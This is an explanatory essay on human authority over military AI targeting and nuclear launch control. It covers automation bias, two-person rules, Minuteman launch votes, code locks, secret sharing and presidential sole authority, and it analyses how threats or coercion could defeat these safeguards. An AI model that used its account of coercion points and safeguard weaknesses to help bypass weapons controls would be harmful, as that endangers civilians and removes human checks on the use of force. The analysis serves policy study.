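# Human authority over military AI, and the risk that operators are pressured or threatened into bypassing safeguards

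## Who gives the order, who must act, and what kinds of pressure they face

Human authority over military AI is the principle that people, not machines, decide when armed forces use force. Armed forces now use AI to search sensor data for possible targets, rank them and recommend what to strike. The United States, among others, promises that a human still makes the decision. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a 2026 Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, a Pentagon official said that commanders remain in charge of every decision. How reliable that promise is depends on the person who must approve the strike. Someone may threaten that person, order them to approve it, rush them or hold them to a quota, and the software's advice may also sway them.

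Command authority is the recognised right to order a military action. An operator is anyone whose act or approval a system needs before it uses force, such as a launch officer or an analyst who checks targets. The right to order an action and the ability to carry it out often belong to different people. A US president, for example, may order a nuclear strike but needs others to carry it out, including launch crews who have no right to order one themselves. A safeguard is any lock, rule, procedure, second person or built-in refusal meant to stop a forbidden or mistaken use of force.

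### From warning to execution

The American nuclear chain is a useful example because its steps are public. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, describes a process that starts with detection by radars and infrared satellites. Staff compare the detection with other sensor data and intelligence. Automated displays present the warning, and staff confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, judges whether North America is under attack. Two sources that work on different physical principles should support that judgment, so that a fault in one kind of sensor isn't mistaken for an attack.

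The president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive the assessment in an emergency conference. Advisers brief the president on the options and their consequences. Only the president can authorise nuclear use. The officers who receive the order authenticate it, and crews carry it out.

A person can interrupt this sequence at almost every step, but their power to do so varies a good deal. Staff at a sensor site can report that their equipment is faulty, and the NORAD commander can judge the warning false. An adviser can only argue, but the president can decline to order a launch or rescind an order already given. Officers further down can reject an order that fails authentication, and they have a duty to refuse an unlawful one. A crew member can decline to perform an action the launch requires.

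Ordinary targeting has the same structure, with lower stakes per decision and far more decisions. An analyst identifies a possible target, staff check it, a commander approves the strike and a unit fires. AI has been introduced mainly at the start of this process. KTVZ, a US broadcaster, published an account of a 2026 video in which the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated the Maven Smart System, software that identifies potential targets for US forces and moves them into a work queue for military leaders. Staff used to do this by hand across eight or nine separate systems.

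In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report that a US Army corps using Maven needed only twenty people to perform about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had relied on more than two thousand. In the 2026 war against Iran, the software reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days. This is more efficient, but some of those two thousand people were also in a position to notice that something looked wrong, and a smaller chain has fewer people who can raise a doubt.

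### Three different failures

Unauthorised use is the use of a weapon without an order from the person entitled to give it, as when a thief fires it or an officer acts alone. When subordinates obey an unlawful order, the order comes from the proper superior, but the law forbids them to carry it out. A lawful order is given by mistake when the right person orders something that would be permissible if the facts were as everyone believed, but they are wrong.

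Safeguards tend to address only one of these problems. A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. It stops a thief, but it does nothing about an unlawful order from a superior who can also release the code. Authentication has the same limit. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) told the US Senate that authentication is meant to establish that an order really comes from the national command authority. He treated whether the people in the chain of command would also recognise a genuine order as legal as a separate question. Training in the duty to refuse addresses that question, but it gives little help to a crew with false information, who see no reason to refuse. A second type of sensor helps against false alarms but not against a rogue officer.

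A remedy for one failure can make another more likely. If a force drills its crews to act on every authenticated order and on nothing else, they become less likely to act without authorization, but also less likely to refuse an order when the law requires them to refuse.

The US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 appears to have been a mistake. It killed at least 157 people, most of them students, according to *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI; other counts reach nearly 200. CIGI says outdated intelligence, not AI, was probably to blame. No lock or code would have prevented the strike, since nobody had stolen anything or forged an order. A check on the age of the intelligence might have, and there seems to have been one. The US command disregarded a warning that the information was badly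 out of date, according to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), a summary of CNN reporting by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. If that is right, "mistake" is a slightly generous label, and how close the case comes to an unlawful order depends on what the commander knew.

### Five kinds of pressure

People in the chain can face at least five kinds of pressure, and each has a recent or well-documented example.

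- Threats of harm to the operator or to others, which the law calls duress. In 2004 robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together, by kidnapping the families of two managers, as Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, recount.
- Rank and punishment. The Minab warning had no force of its own once the command chose to disregard it, and a subordinate who disagrees with such a choice must defy people with power over his or her career and liberty.
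- Deadlines. In a nuclear crisis the president would have to direct a response under what the Carnegie Endowment (2019) calls "extraordinarily intense time pressure".
- Quotas and group expectation. US Army reviewers gave Major Nidal Hasan nothing but positive evaluations before he killed thirteen people at Fort Hood in 2009, partly because, as Bunn and Sagan explain, a shortage of officers made a bad rating a way of causing trouble.
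- A machine's confident advice. In 2026 an AI-generated report wrongly identified nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese ship in the Middle East, an error that, by the account of Democratic senators in Report, nearly led to a conflict.

The bank that was robbed had a two-person rule, which requires two qualified people to act together to take a critical step. The rule depends on the two being independent, so that if one is compromised, the other is not, but the kidnappers pressured both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or pressure makes several safeguards fail at once. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him. Bunn and Sagan conclude that no background check or staff monitoring can prevent people from acting to protect their families.

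Machine advice differs from the other four because the person may not feel any pressure at all. An analyst who trusts a good system may feel only that the work is going well. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting errors into errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. Earlier research that they cite found more such errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, even though buyers want accuracy. Blanket suspicion isn't the solution either, because people also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even with evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgment.

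These pressures combine. A deadline makes the machine's answer harder to check, and a quota makes checking it look like shirking.

### The always/never dilemma

Giving more people a veto could guard against individual failures, but it could also stop a proper order from being carried out. Feaver calls this conflict the always/never dilemma. For deterrence to work, an adversary must believe that nuclear weapons will always function when properly ordered, even after a devastating attack. The weapons must also never go off by accident or without authority, because a single detonation could be catastrophic. Measures that serve one demand can damage the other. In a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the nuclear scholar Scott Sagan concludes that political leaders have asked the military for the impossible.

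Some arithmetic shows how the cost arises. Suppose that n people must all consent before a weapon fires. Each goes along with an improper order with probability c, and each refuses or fails to carry out a proper one with probability r. If they act independently, an improper order gets through with probability cⁿ, and a proper order fails with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Now add a probability s that one shared pressure, such as a threat to everyone's family, makes all of them comply at once. The chance that an improper order gets through becomes s + (1 − s)cⁿ, which never falls below s however many people there are. With invented values of 10% for c, 2% for r and 5% for s, the results are these:

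| People who must consent | Improper order succeeds, people independent | Improper order succeeds, with shared pressure | Proper order fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |

The second person is worth having in either case. Under shared pressure, though, the third lowers the risk of an improper launch by less than one percentage point and raises the risk of a failed proper one by nearly two. The real values are unknown, and a country might reasonably accept many failed launches to avoid one wrongful one. Still, a veto adds some risk that a proper launch will fail, and it protects less against improper launches when the same pressure can reach everybody.

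Loosening control also carries risks. Leaders can authorise lower commanders in advance to fire, so that a first strike on the capital can't disarm the country. Feaver warns that this makes it more likely that someone unauthorised or confused will use the weapons, and the political scientist Giles David Arceneaux argues that delegating this power early in a crisis endangers stability between the two sides. Tighter rules don't always give leaders more control, however. Feaver observes that when procedures become cumbersome enough to stop people from doing their jobs, they invent workarounds that their superiors may not know about. He favours reforms that allow more time for deliberation, provided that the weapons stay usable.

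### In the loop, on the loop, and free to refuse

A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it uses force, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. The difference matters most when the person does nothing. If an operator freezes, hesitates or loses the connection, the first system does not attack, but the second can.

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Whether a given weapon counts as one in practice may depend as much on policy as on engineering. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril. The drone can run an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in 2023 the company's chief executive described a procedure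 in which the operator makes the final decision on each target. This is a real safeguard, but a change of procedure could remove it.

Decision-support software ranks, recommends or summarises for a person who formally decides, and does not fire weapons itself. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that autonomous weapons operate only when a mission is carried out, whereas decision support is used in several phases of targeting. Rules written for weapons may therefore not cover it. The US Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which on a plain reading leaves out software that only recommends targets.

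The directive is also weaker on human approval than many people suppose. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote it, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the words "human in the loop" do not appear in it. But Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, published by the US National Defense University, read it as mandating human involvement in all operational engagements. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since a 2022 policy kept a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. For other weapons, the US is moving away from keeping a human in the loop. According to NDTV, the US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

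Horowitz would drop "human in the loop" and similar phrases. Many ordinary missiles can't be recalled after launch, he argues, so the standard was never constant supervision but an informed decision to use force by an accountable commander. This is a fair objection to treating the final button press as the decision that matters most. But it moves the problem of pressure up the chain of command without removing it, because the commander too may have had ninety seconds to decide, a superior on the line and a screen that listed one option first.

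Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission in September 2026 that the person who approves a strike may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Annett and Giordano add that the system's ranking and framing narrow a person's judgment before they begin to exercise it. Even an operator who fully understands the system's error and has time to challenge it is not free to refuse if refusal means prison or a child's death.

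Approval records don't establish whether an operator is exercising judgment. A hundred approvals in a row could come from a careful operator with an excellent system or from one who stopped looking after the tenth. Better evidence would be cases where an operator refused, the refusal stood, and the operator wasn't ruined for it.

Four questions therefore apply to each case, from the missile crew to the targeting cell. Who had the authority to order the act? What pressure did the people who had to carry it out or approve it face? What safeguard stood in the way, and did it address the failure that was actually likely to happen? Did the safeguard work? The last question is often the hardest to answer, because when nothing terrible happens, the safeguard may have worked or may never have been tested.

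## American missile crews: code locks, two-person control and launch votes

By the early 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons on allied airfields in Europe, and some were loaded on aircraft with foreign pilots in the cockpit. On one German runway the only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When visitors asked what he would do if the pilot took off on a whim or on German orders, he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead. The story comes from Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and opens *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering.

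Wiesner worried that a host country's army might seize the weapons. Host countries such as Greece and Turkey were not especially stable, and the token American guard forces could not have stopped it. He also worried that an American commander might act alone. Under enough pressure, even a sane and loyal commander might persuade himself that Washington would approve if it understood his situation.

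Kennedy acted in June 1962 with the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM 160, 1962). In an attached memo, Wiesner listed four things that a coded lock might do, in order of technical difficulty: stop a single psychotic individual, satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control, keep American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle, and make weapons useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized them. Wiesner thought that existing measures already dealt with part of the psychotic-individual problem, and that nothing would fully deal with seizure until engineers could build weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock.

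He priced five programmes. The cheapest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the most expensive, at about $23 million, which covered every weapon that the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands, including those for its own forces. The memorandum predates the Cuban missile crisis by four months, but the textbook chapter presents the decision as a response to the crisis, in which the Soviet submarine B-59 came close to firing a nuclear torpedo.

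The code lock was called the permissive action link. Its codes grew from four digits to six and then twelve. Installation was slow, and some twenty years after development began, about half of the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit locks.

A code lock gives control to whoever has the code, even if its designers intended someone else to have it. Wiesner told Kennedy that commanders could hold the combination at any level, and that releasing it in an emergency to the American custodian beside the weapon would restore the readiness of 1962. But anyone able to frighten the custodian could then get the lock opened, as dangerous a situation as in 1962.

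The extent to which the locks were meant to restrain Americans is disputed. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin argues that their purpose was to prevent physical capture, by allies or by an invading Soviet army, and had nothing to do with American launch officers. He is right about the missiles based in the United States. Kennedy's order did not cover them, and in August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* postponed a decision on locks for the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until a feasibility report was ready. His account is too narrow for the weapons in Europe, because Wiesner's memo explicitly mentions unauthorised use by "our own" forces. Bellovin's 2004 slides, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, also list "rogue (or pressured) U.S. troops" among those the locks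 guard against.

### Authorization, environment, intent

American designers settled on three conditions that must all hold before a warhead detonates. The first is "authorization", which means that the president or a lawful successor must have approved the use of that weapon, and a code carries the approval to it. The second is "environment", which means that sensors must register the physical conditions of a real delivery, such as hard acceleration and then free fall for a missile warhead, or thousands of times the force of gravity for an artillery shell. The third is "intent", which means that the officer commanding the unit must give an unmistakable signal to use the weapon.

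Two switches called stronglinks enforce the last two conditions, and each unlocks only when it receives its own pattern of electrical pulses. The weapon is allowed to store the pattern for trajectory, but a human must enter the one for intent, which the weapon is not allowed to store. According to *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the Pentagon's nuclear handbook, the chance of a nuclear detonation before the proper signals arrive must stay below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident.

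These numbers cover accidents such as lightning, fire, dropped bombs and faulty wiring. "Intent" here is an engineering term. An officer who enters the signal at gunpoint produces the same pulses as one who enters it willingly, and no sensor in the weapon can distinguish the two, so protection against coercion has to come from the arrangements around the weapon.

### From the coded order to the key turn

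The Minuteman system has the best-documented arrangements of this kind. After the president gives an order, the Pentagon's command centre turns it into a message of about 150 characters. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a 2025 report for the Federation of American Scientists, the message contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that authenticate the order and codes that unlock the missiles. Staff could send it within a minute of hearing the president's decision.

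Two officers receive the launch order in an underground capsule, the launch control centre. They open a safe with two combination locks, so neither can open it alone. Inside are the launch keys and the sealed authenticators, containers of codes that nobody may see until they are needed. According to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016), the codes for a launch order work only once, and a damaged container becomes invalid immediately. The officers compare the code in the container with the one in the message. If they match, the officers enter the number of the strike plan, use the unlock codes to enable the missiles, and turn their keys together at the appointed time. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both at once.

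The two locks and two keys are based on the two-person rule, which the Pentagon applies whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each person must know the task well enough to spot a wrong or unauthorised action by the other. Whether that person can also stop the action depends on things like the distance between the switches.

When a crew turns its keys, its capsule sends one launch vote, and the missiles need votes from two capsules to launch. *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese from an Air Force public affairs office, quotes a code controller who compares enabling the missile to cocking a pistol and the vote to pulling the trigger. Missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives, and nobody can recall or disarm them after launch.

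Missile crews had a saying that if the site's cook brought the order down with lunch, and it was complete and authenticated, they were to act on it. The check applies to the message, whoever delivers it, which makes forgery very hard. But a crew could not learn from the message's publicly listed contents why the president wants the strike or whether anyone objected.

### Counting the votes

Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and any two crews can launch them. Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would therefore go ahead even if the other six officers refused.

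Suppose that each crew refuses independently with probability r. Refusal blocks the launch only if at most one crew votes for it, so at least four of the five must refuse. The probability of exactly four refusals is 5r⁴(1 − r), and that of five is r⁵. The sum of the two gives these results:

| Chance that a given crew refuses | Chance that the launch is blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% |
| 25% | 1.6% |
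| 50% | 19% |
| 75% | 63% |
| 90% | 92% |

Each crew would have to be about 69% likely to refuse before the squadron had an even chance of blocking the order. Both officers in a capsule must turn their keys, so one officer can block a crew's launch vote. The outcome therefore also depends on how the refusing officers are distributed: four in four different capsules could block a launch that six in three capsules could not.

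It is doubtful that the crews would decide independently, and this may help block an order. If an order came on a quiet day with no crisis in the news, all five crews would have the same reason to doubt it. In the extreme case where they all reach the same decision, a 50% chance of refusal would block half of such orders, compared with 19% if the crews decided independently. A crisis would have the opposite effect, since every crew would have the same reason to believe the order.

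The system was built to guard against crews trying to launch without an order. Suppose each of the five crews has a 1% chance of trying this, again independently. The probability that at least two would try at the same time is about 0.1%, a tenth of the risk from one crew that could launch alone. They would also need the unlock codes, and the other crews could interfere. "Even if we tried our hardest, there are other capsules that would stop us," a crew commander told Stars and Stripes (2025).

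Crews would use an inhibit command, which tells the missiles to disregard a launch. They test it every day on all their launchers, using the real inhibit code, because nuclear safety rules require proof that it works. The command doesn't work in every condition. For example, a missile whose guidance set has failed will not process it. Wiese adds that several crews acting together can override a crew that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. He doesn't say how long an inhibit command holds a missile back or how long the override takes, so a dissenting crew might delay an authorised launch for an unknown time but could not count on stopping it.

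Besides the five crews, an aircraft with launch equipment can supply a vote, and it can launch the missiles by itself if the ground crews are dead or compromised. Its control is normally restricted until the ground crews allow it or the silos lose contact with them. According to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, contact is lost when no crew answers a prompt, sent every six hours, within ten minutes. The missiles can then receive a command from an aircraft, but they launch only if someone sends a valid code. Because an aircraft might replace some of the missing votes, the figures in the table are upper limits on what refusal by crews could achieve.

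The design makes it hard for one crew either to start a war or to prevent an authorised one. The Air Force openly wants both, and calls them nuclear surety and positive control. If an order is authentic but unlawful, a crew's refusal protects the consciences and legal position of its two members but does little to protect the people the missiles are aimed at.

### Sharing a secret

The same choice appears in secret sharing, a branch of mathematics that nuclear command helped to inspire. From the late 1970s American planners feared that a Soviet strike on Washington would kill everyone who could release the codes, leaving the arsenal intact but useless. One answer is to let several commanders release a code jointly. Requiring every commander to contribute a part is risky because some may be dead. *Nuclear Command and Control* adds that some may not consent "without discussion or query" to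 the end of the world. In 1979 George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found ways to divide a secret among n people so that any k of them can recover it and fewer than k learn nothing about it.

Take three commanders, any two of whom should be able to recover the secret 7. Choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, say y = 7 + 3x, and do all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Each commander gets one point on the line:

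- x = 1 gives y = 10, so the first share is (1, 10).
- x = 2 gives 13, which leaves 2, so the second share is (2, 2).
- x = 3 gives 16, which leaves 5, so the third share is (3, 5).

Two points determine a line. The slope from (1, 10) to (2, 2) is 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7. The other two pairs also give 7. One share alone gives no information about the secret, because for each of the eleven possible secrets, exactly one line passes through both that secret at x = 0 and the share's point.

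The point (2, 2) helps to recover 7 whether its owner offered it freely, sold it or gave it up to save a child. In any scheme where k of n holders must act, an attacker has to corrupt or coerce k of them, and stopping an order takes n − k + 1 refusals. For the three commanders, both numbers are two. For the five Minuteman crews, an attacker needs two crews, and stopping an order takes four. Adding holders without raising k helps the system survive deaths and refusals, but it also gives a blackmailer more people to choose from.

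### When one threat reaches both officers

Some invented numbers show what a common-cause failure, like the kidnappings in the Northern Bank robbery, would do to a launch crew. Suppose that in ordinary circumstances each officer in a capsule has a 1% chance of yielding to pressure to act without authority, independently of the other. Suppose also that in 2% of cases a single threat hits both of them, for example because someone holds both families, and that each then yields with probability 0.5. The chance that both yield is

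0.98 × 0.01² + 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.0051, or 0.51%.

Assessed separately, each officer yields in 1.98% of cases. If the officers yielded independently, both would yield in 0.039% of cases (1.98% squared). The true figure is thirteen times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the rare threat that both officers face.

A second crew helps if the same threat can't reach it. If the capsules face threats independently, the probability that both crews yield is 0.0051², or about 0.0026%. If the 2% threat falls on all four officers at once, the probability is 0.125%, nearly fifty times as high. It therefore matters a good deal that the second vote comes from a different crew in another capsule, though it would matter less if a group could find both crews' families on the same base.

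Public sources describe only one duress signal in the Minuteman procedures, and it is used by the guard above ground. When a relief crew arrives, the guard calls the capsule to ask for entry, and an authentication code confirms both his identity and that he isn't acting under duress. This is a sensible protection against an intruder standing next to him, but it depends on his willingness to raise the alarm. If his family is being held captive elsewhere, he may prefer to act as if nothing is wrong.

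Personnel reliability screening, the other human safeguard, begins before an officer enters a capsule. Candidates undergo a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a file review and an interview. Monitoring continues for as long as they hold the job, and they must report problems in themselves and their colleagues. According to *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, officers can have their certification suspended, without it counting against them, because of stress at home, a relative's death, bad debts or a prescription that causes drowsiness. Clerks also stamp family members' medical records so that doctors know they are treating an officer's family.

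A programme like this should catch many people who are ill, indebted or angry. It reveals little about how a healthy, solvent and loyal officer would respond to a kidnapping, which is the case that Bunn and Sagan thought no background check could solve. Wiese writes that the programme weeds out both people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. In terms of the table above, the Air Force deliberately selects for a low r. There is a reasonable case for this, since a deterrent deters less if its crews might not fire, but the selection also makes the crews a weaker check on an unlawful order.

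### The code in the capsule

The surest protection against coercion is to keep the unlock code out of the launch capsule, where a captor could force the crew to give it up. Without the code, someone who seizes two crews and coerces all four officers still can't launch. For about the first fifteen years of the Minuteman force, however, the code appears to have been in the capsule.

The main witness is Bruce Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 and later became a leading scholar of nuclear command. According to the National Park Service, he was in charge of ten missiles and had backup responsibility for forty more. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described asking Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed about the locks on these missiles. The same work made public a story that has circulated ever since,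 that the secret code was 00000000 and every crew knew it.

The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that a code of eight zeroes "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by citing the missile crews' manuals. In an edition in force in 1973, crews were instructed to keep the eight thumbwheels on the enabling panel at 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist in that edition includes a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering any other code. An instruction to insert an unlock code appears only in the March 1978 edition, after new panels had replaced the old ones in 1977.

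Bellovin objects that Blair confused permissive action links, which are part of the warhead, with use controls, which govern the missile. He has a point about the terminology. A permissive action link protects a warhead in storage and transit, and technicians unlock it before they mount the warhead on the missile, so it never restrained a crew. But even if eight zeroes don't count as a code, it is hard to dispute Blair's main claim that crews had the means to launch, because Strategic Air Command was taking steps to remove it. His best evidence is the Air Force's classified history for 1977, since released, which states that the command needed to end the capsule's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from it.

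In 1977 Blair and the political scientist Garry Brewer warned in print that terrorists might seize launch posts or coerce the people in them. Bellovin believes that officials reacted swiftly, and the date of the new panels fits. The official history gives a different reason. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, and the remaining ones would need to sleep on duty. The two-person rule would not protect the capsule while one officer slept, so the command looked for a technical substitute. On this evidence, the United States got its best defence against a coerced missile crew largely because it wanted to let one officer sleep on duty. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on shift all along, against the rules.

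*Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes a gap in this defence, which holds only until the president's first launch order. For a limited strike, crews normally receive codes for particular missiles only. But a president who expects to lose communications, or who wants backup strikes ready, has reasons to release more, up to a universal code that unlocks every missile. Crews would then have the codes in their capsules again, and any two crews could fire without further authority. New codes have to be physically delivered to each base, and changing them often takes a full day for land-based missiles and days or weeks for some submarines. Protection against a rogue or coerced crew would therefore be weakest during a nuclear war that someone was still trying to limit.

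### Five checks at Minot

These safeguards depend on people following the procedures. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported two cases in which crews left the door of a launch centre open against the rules. Neither compromised the missiles' security, and the general in charge called the problem one of discipline, not training. Blair cites nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, a figure obtained through a freedom of information request. They ranged from broken equipment to deliberate violations of safety rules.

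The worst known lapse of recent decades happened in August 2007, when airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a bomber with six cruise missiles that carried live nuclear warheads. They were supposed to be moving unarmed missiles to Louisiana. *Nuclear Command and Control* goes through the checks that should have caught the mistake:

- Handlers in the storage area had to compare the missiles with a schedule, but the schedule was out of date.
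- The ground crew had to wait for that inspection to finish, and did not.
- They also had to look through a small window in each missile to see whether the warhead was real, and did not.
- The driver called in the identification numbers to a control centre, where nobody checked them.
- The aircraft's navigator inspected before take-off, but not the wing that held the live missiles.

The bomber flew to Louisiana and stood unguarded on the runway for nine hours before a ground crew discovered the weapons on board, which by then had been missing for 36 hours.

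If each of five checks misses an error one time in ten, and they fail independently, all five miss it one time in 100,000. The checks at Minot weren't independent. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist, and each person could assume that someone else had checked or would check. If a whole unit works this way one day in a hundred, and every check then fails, the chance that an error gets through is about one in a hundred, however many checks the procedure requires.

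## The US president's sole authority and the officers who receive the order

A missile crew acts on a message that it believes comes from the president. Under sole authority, only the president may order the use of American nuclear weapons, and no one else has to consent. Knight-Boyle traces this power mainly to policy tradition, though its defenders usually also cite the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. The Pentagon reaffirmed sole authority in 2024. In a 2023 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61% of Americans said the policy made them somewhat or very uncomfortable.

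### A rule made to restrain generals

President Truman had less to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima than people often assume. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the July 1945 directive, which told commanders to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". Truman took control on 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had reported that a third bomb would soon be ready, and Marshall replied that nobody was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. A cabinet member's diary for that day records Truman saying that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

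A 1946 law gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian commission and let the president decide when to hand any of them to the armed forces. The bombs had no locks yet, so whoever held one could detonate it. When the defense secretary, James Forrestal, pressed for military custody in July 1948, Truman replied that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. That September the National Security Council adopted the conclusions of NSC-30, a paper on atomic warfare. They reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, "when he considers such decision to be required", and placed no limit on when he could make it.

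Truman and his successors also declined to share the decision with allies. Britain repeatedly asked for a promise of consultation but got only a qualified one. In 1962 the United States and Britain told NATO that they would consult their allies on nuclear use "if time permits". By then the reason for sole authority was changing. Truman wanted to prevent hasty use, but the main argument today, as Knight-Boyle observes, is that one person can order a strike quickly.

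### Minutes from warning to launch

Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, gives these times for a missile attack on the United States and the American response:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Flight of a missile from the other side of the world | 30 minutes |
| Flight of a missile from a forward-deployed submarine | 15 minutes |
| Briefing the president on the options, in some high-threat cases | as little as 30 seconds |
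| President's deliberation and decision | 6 minutes or less |
| Identity check | a few seconds |
| Writing and sending the order | about 2 minutes |
| Minuteman crews' launch checklist | a little over 1 minute |

As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision. If a nearby submarine attacks, about ten minutes remain to detect the incoming missiles, judge whether they are real, assemble the emergency conference, brief the president and reach a decision. The president therefore has well under ten minutes to hear the briefing and decide.

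A military aide who is always near the president carries the "football", a satchel of war plans that includes a single page showing the main choices. In the conference, the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, explains the options and their consequences. The president may then ask for advice from everyone on the call, or from nobody. Staff at the Pentagon's command centre listen in and start to prepare the order before the president has decided.

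A duty officer checks the president's identity by reading out a sequence of letters, and the president replies with the matching response from a laminated card called the "biscuit". Blair and colleagues explain that the military takes a match as proof that the order comes from the president or the next surviving successor. A match doesn't show whether that person is sane, sober or under threat. The card can also go missing. President Clinton reportedly lost his for months, and the FBI recovered President Reagan's codes from a hospital bin after the attempt on his life in 1981.

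The command centre and its alternates hold the codes that go into the launch order, so a president can't bypass their staff. But staff who have heard the president give a genuine order have no procedural reason to hold it back.

Advisers can object only if they are on the call with the president. According to Blair, in exercises and real incidents over the decade before 2018, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

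Officers call the pressure on the president "jamming". General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that American policy was to be able to absorb a first wave of attacks, but that the military never accepted this in practice and built a process that pushed the president to launch before the first warhead arrived. Much like an analyst with a queue of targets, the president then faces a deadline, a short list of options and a room full of people who expect approval. No false alarm during the Cold War was serious enough for anyone to notify the president. More countries now test and fire missiles, and Blair reports that officials have since notified presidents of ambiguous threats several times.

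### A strike that nobody else suggested

If a president raises nuclear use without any warning of attack, the officers have time to ask why, propose alternatives and send for lawyers. Blair expects that a first strike would normally follow close consultation and perhaps a long period of planning and visible preparation.

The time officers have to object also depends on the weapon. Bombers on full alert would need about eight hours to reach their launch points, which leaves time to recall them. Submarines could fire about 15 minutes after the order, but if the alert level had not been raised beforehand, they would surface to confirm it. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) mentions at least one submarine captain who said that in peacetime he would insist on both confirmation and a justification. Land-based missiles leave the least time to object. A president can call the conference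 without notice in the middle of the night, and nobody on the call has a veto. The defense secretary's only role is to give advice if the president asks for it, although many people believe the secretary must confirm the order.

Senior officials have twice tried to add their own check. In 1974, during the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reportedly told the Pentagon to consult them before carrying out any strange orders from President Nixon. On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd of President Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the launch procedure with the officers of the Pentagon's command centre. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa later reported that he told the officers he had to be involved.

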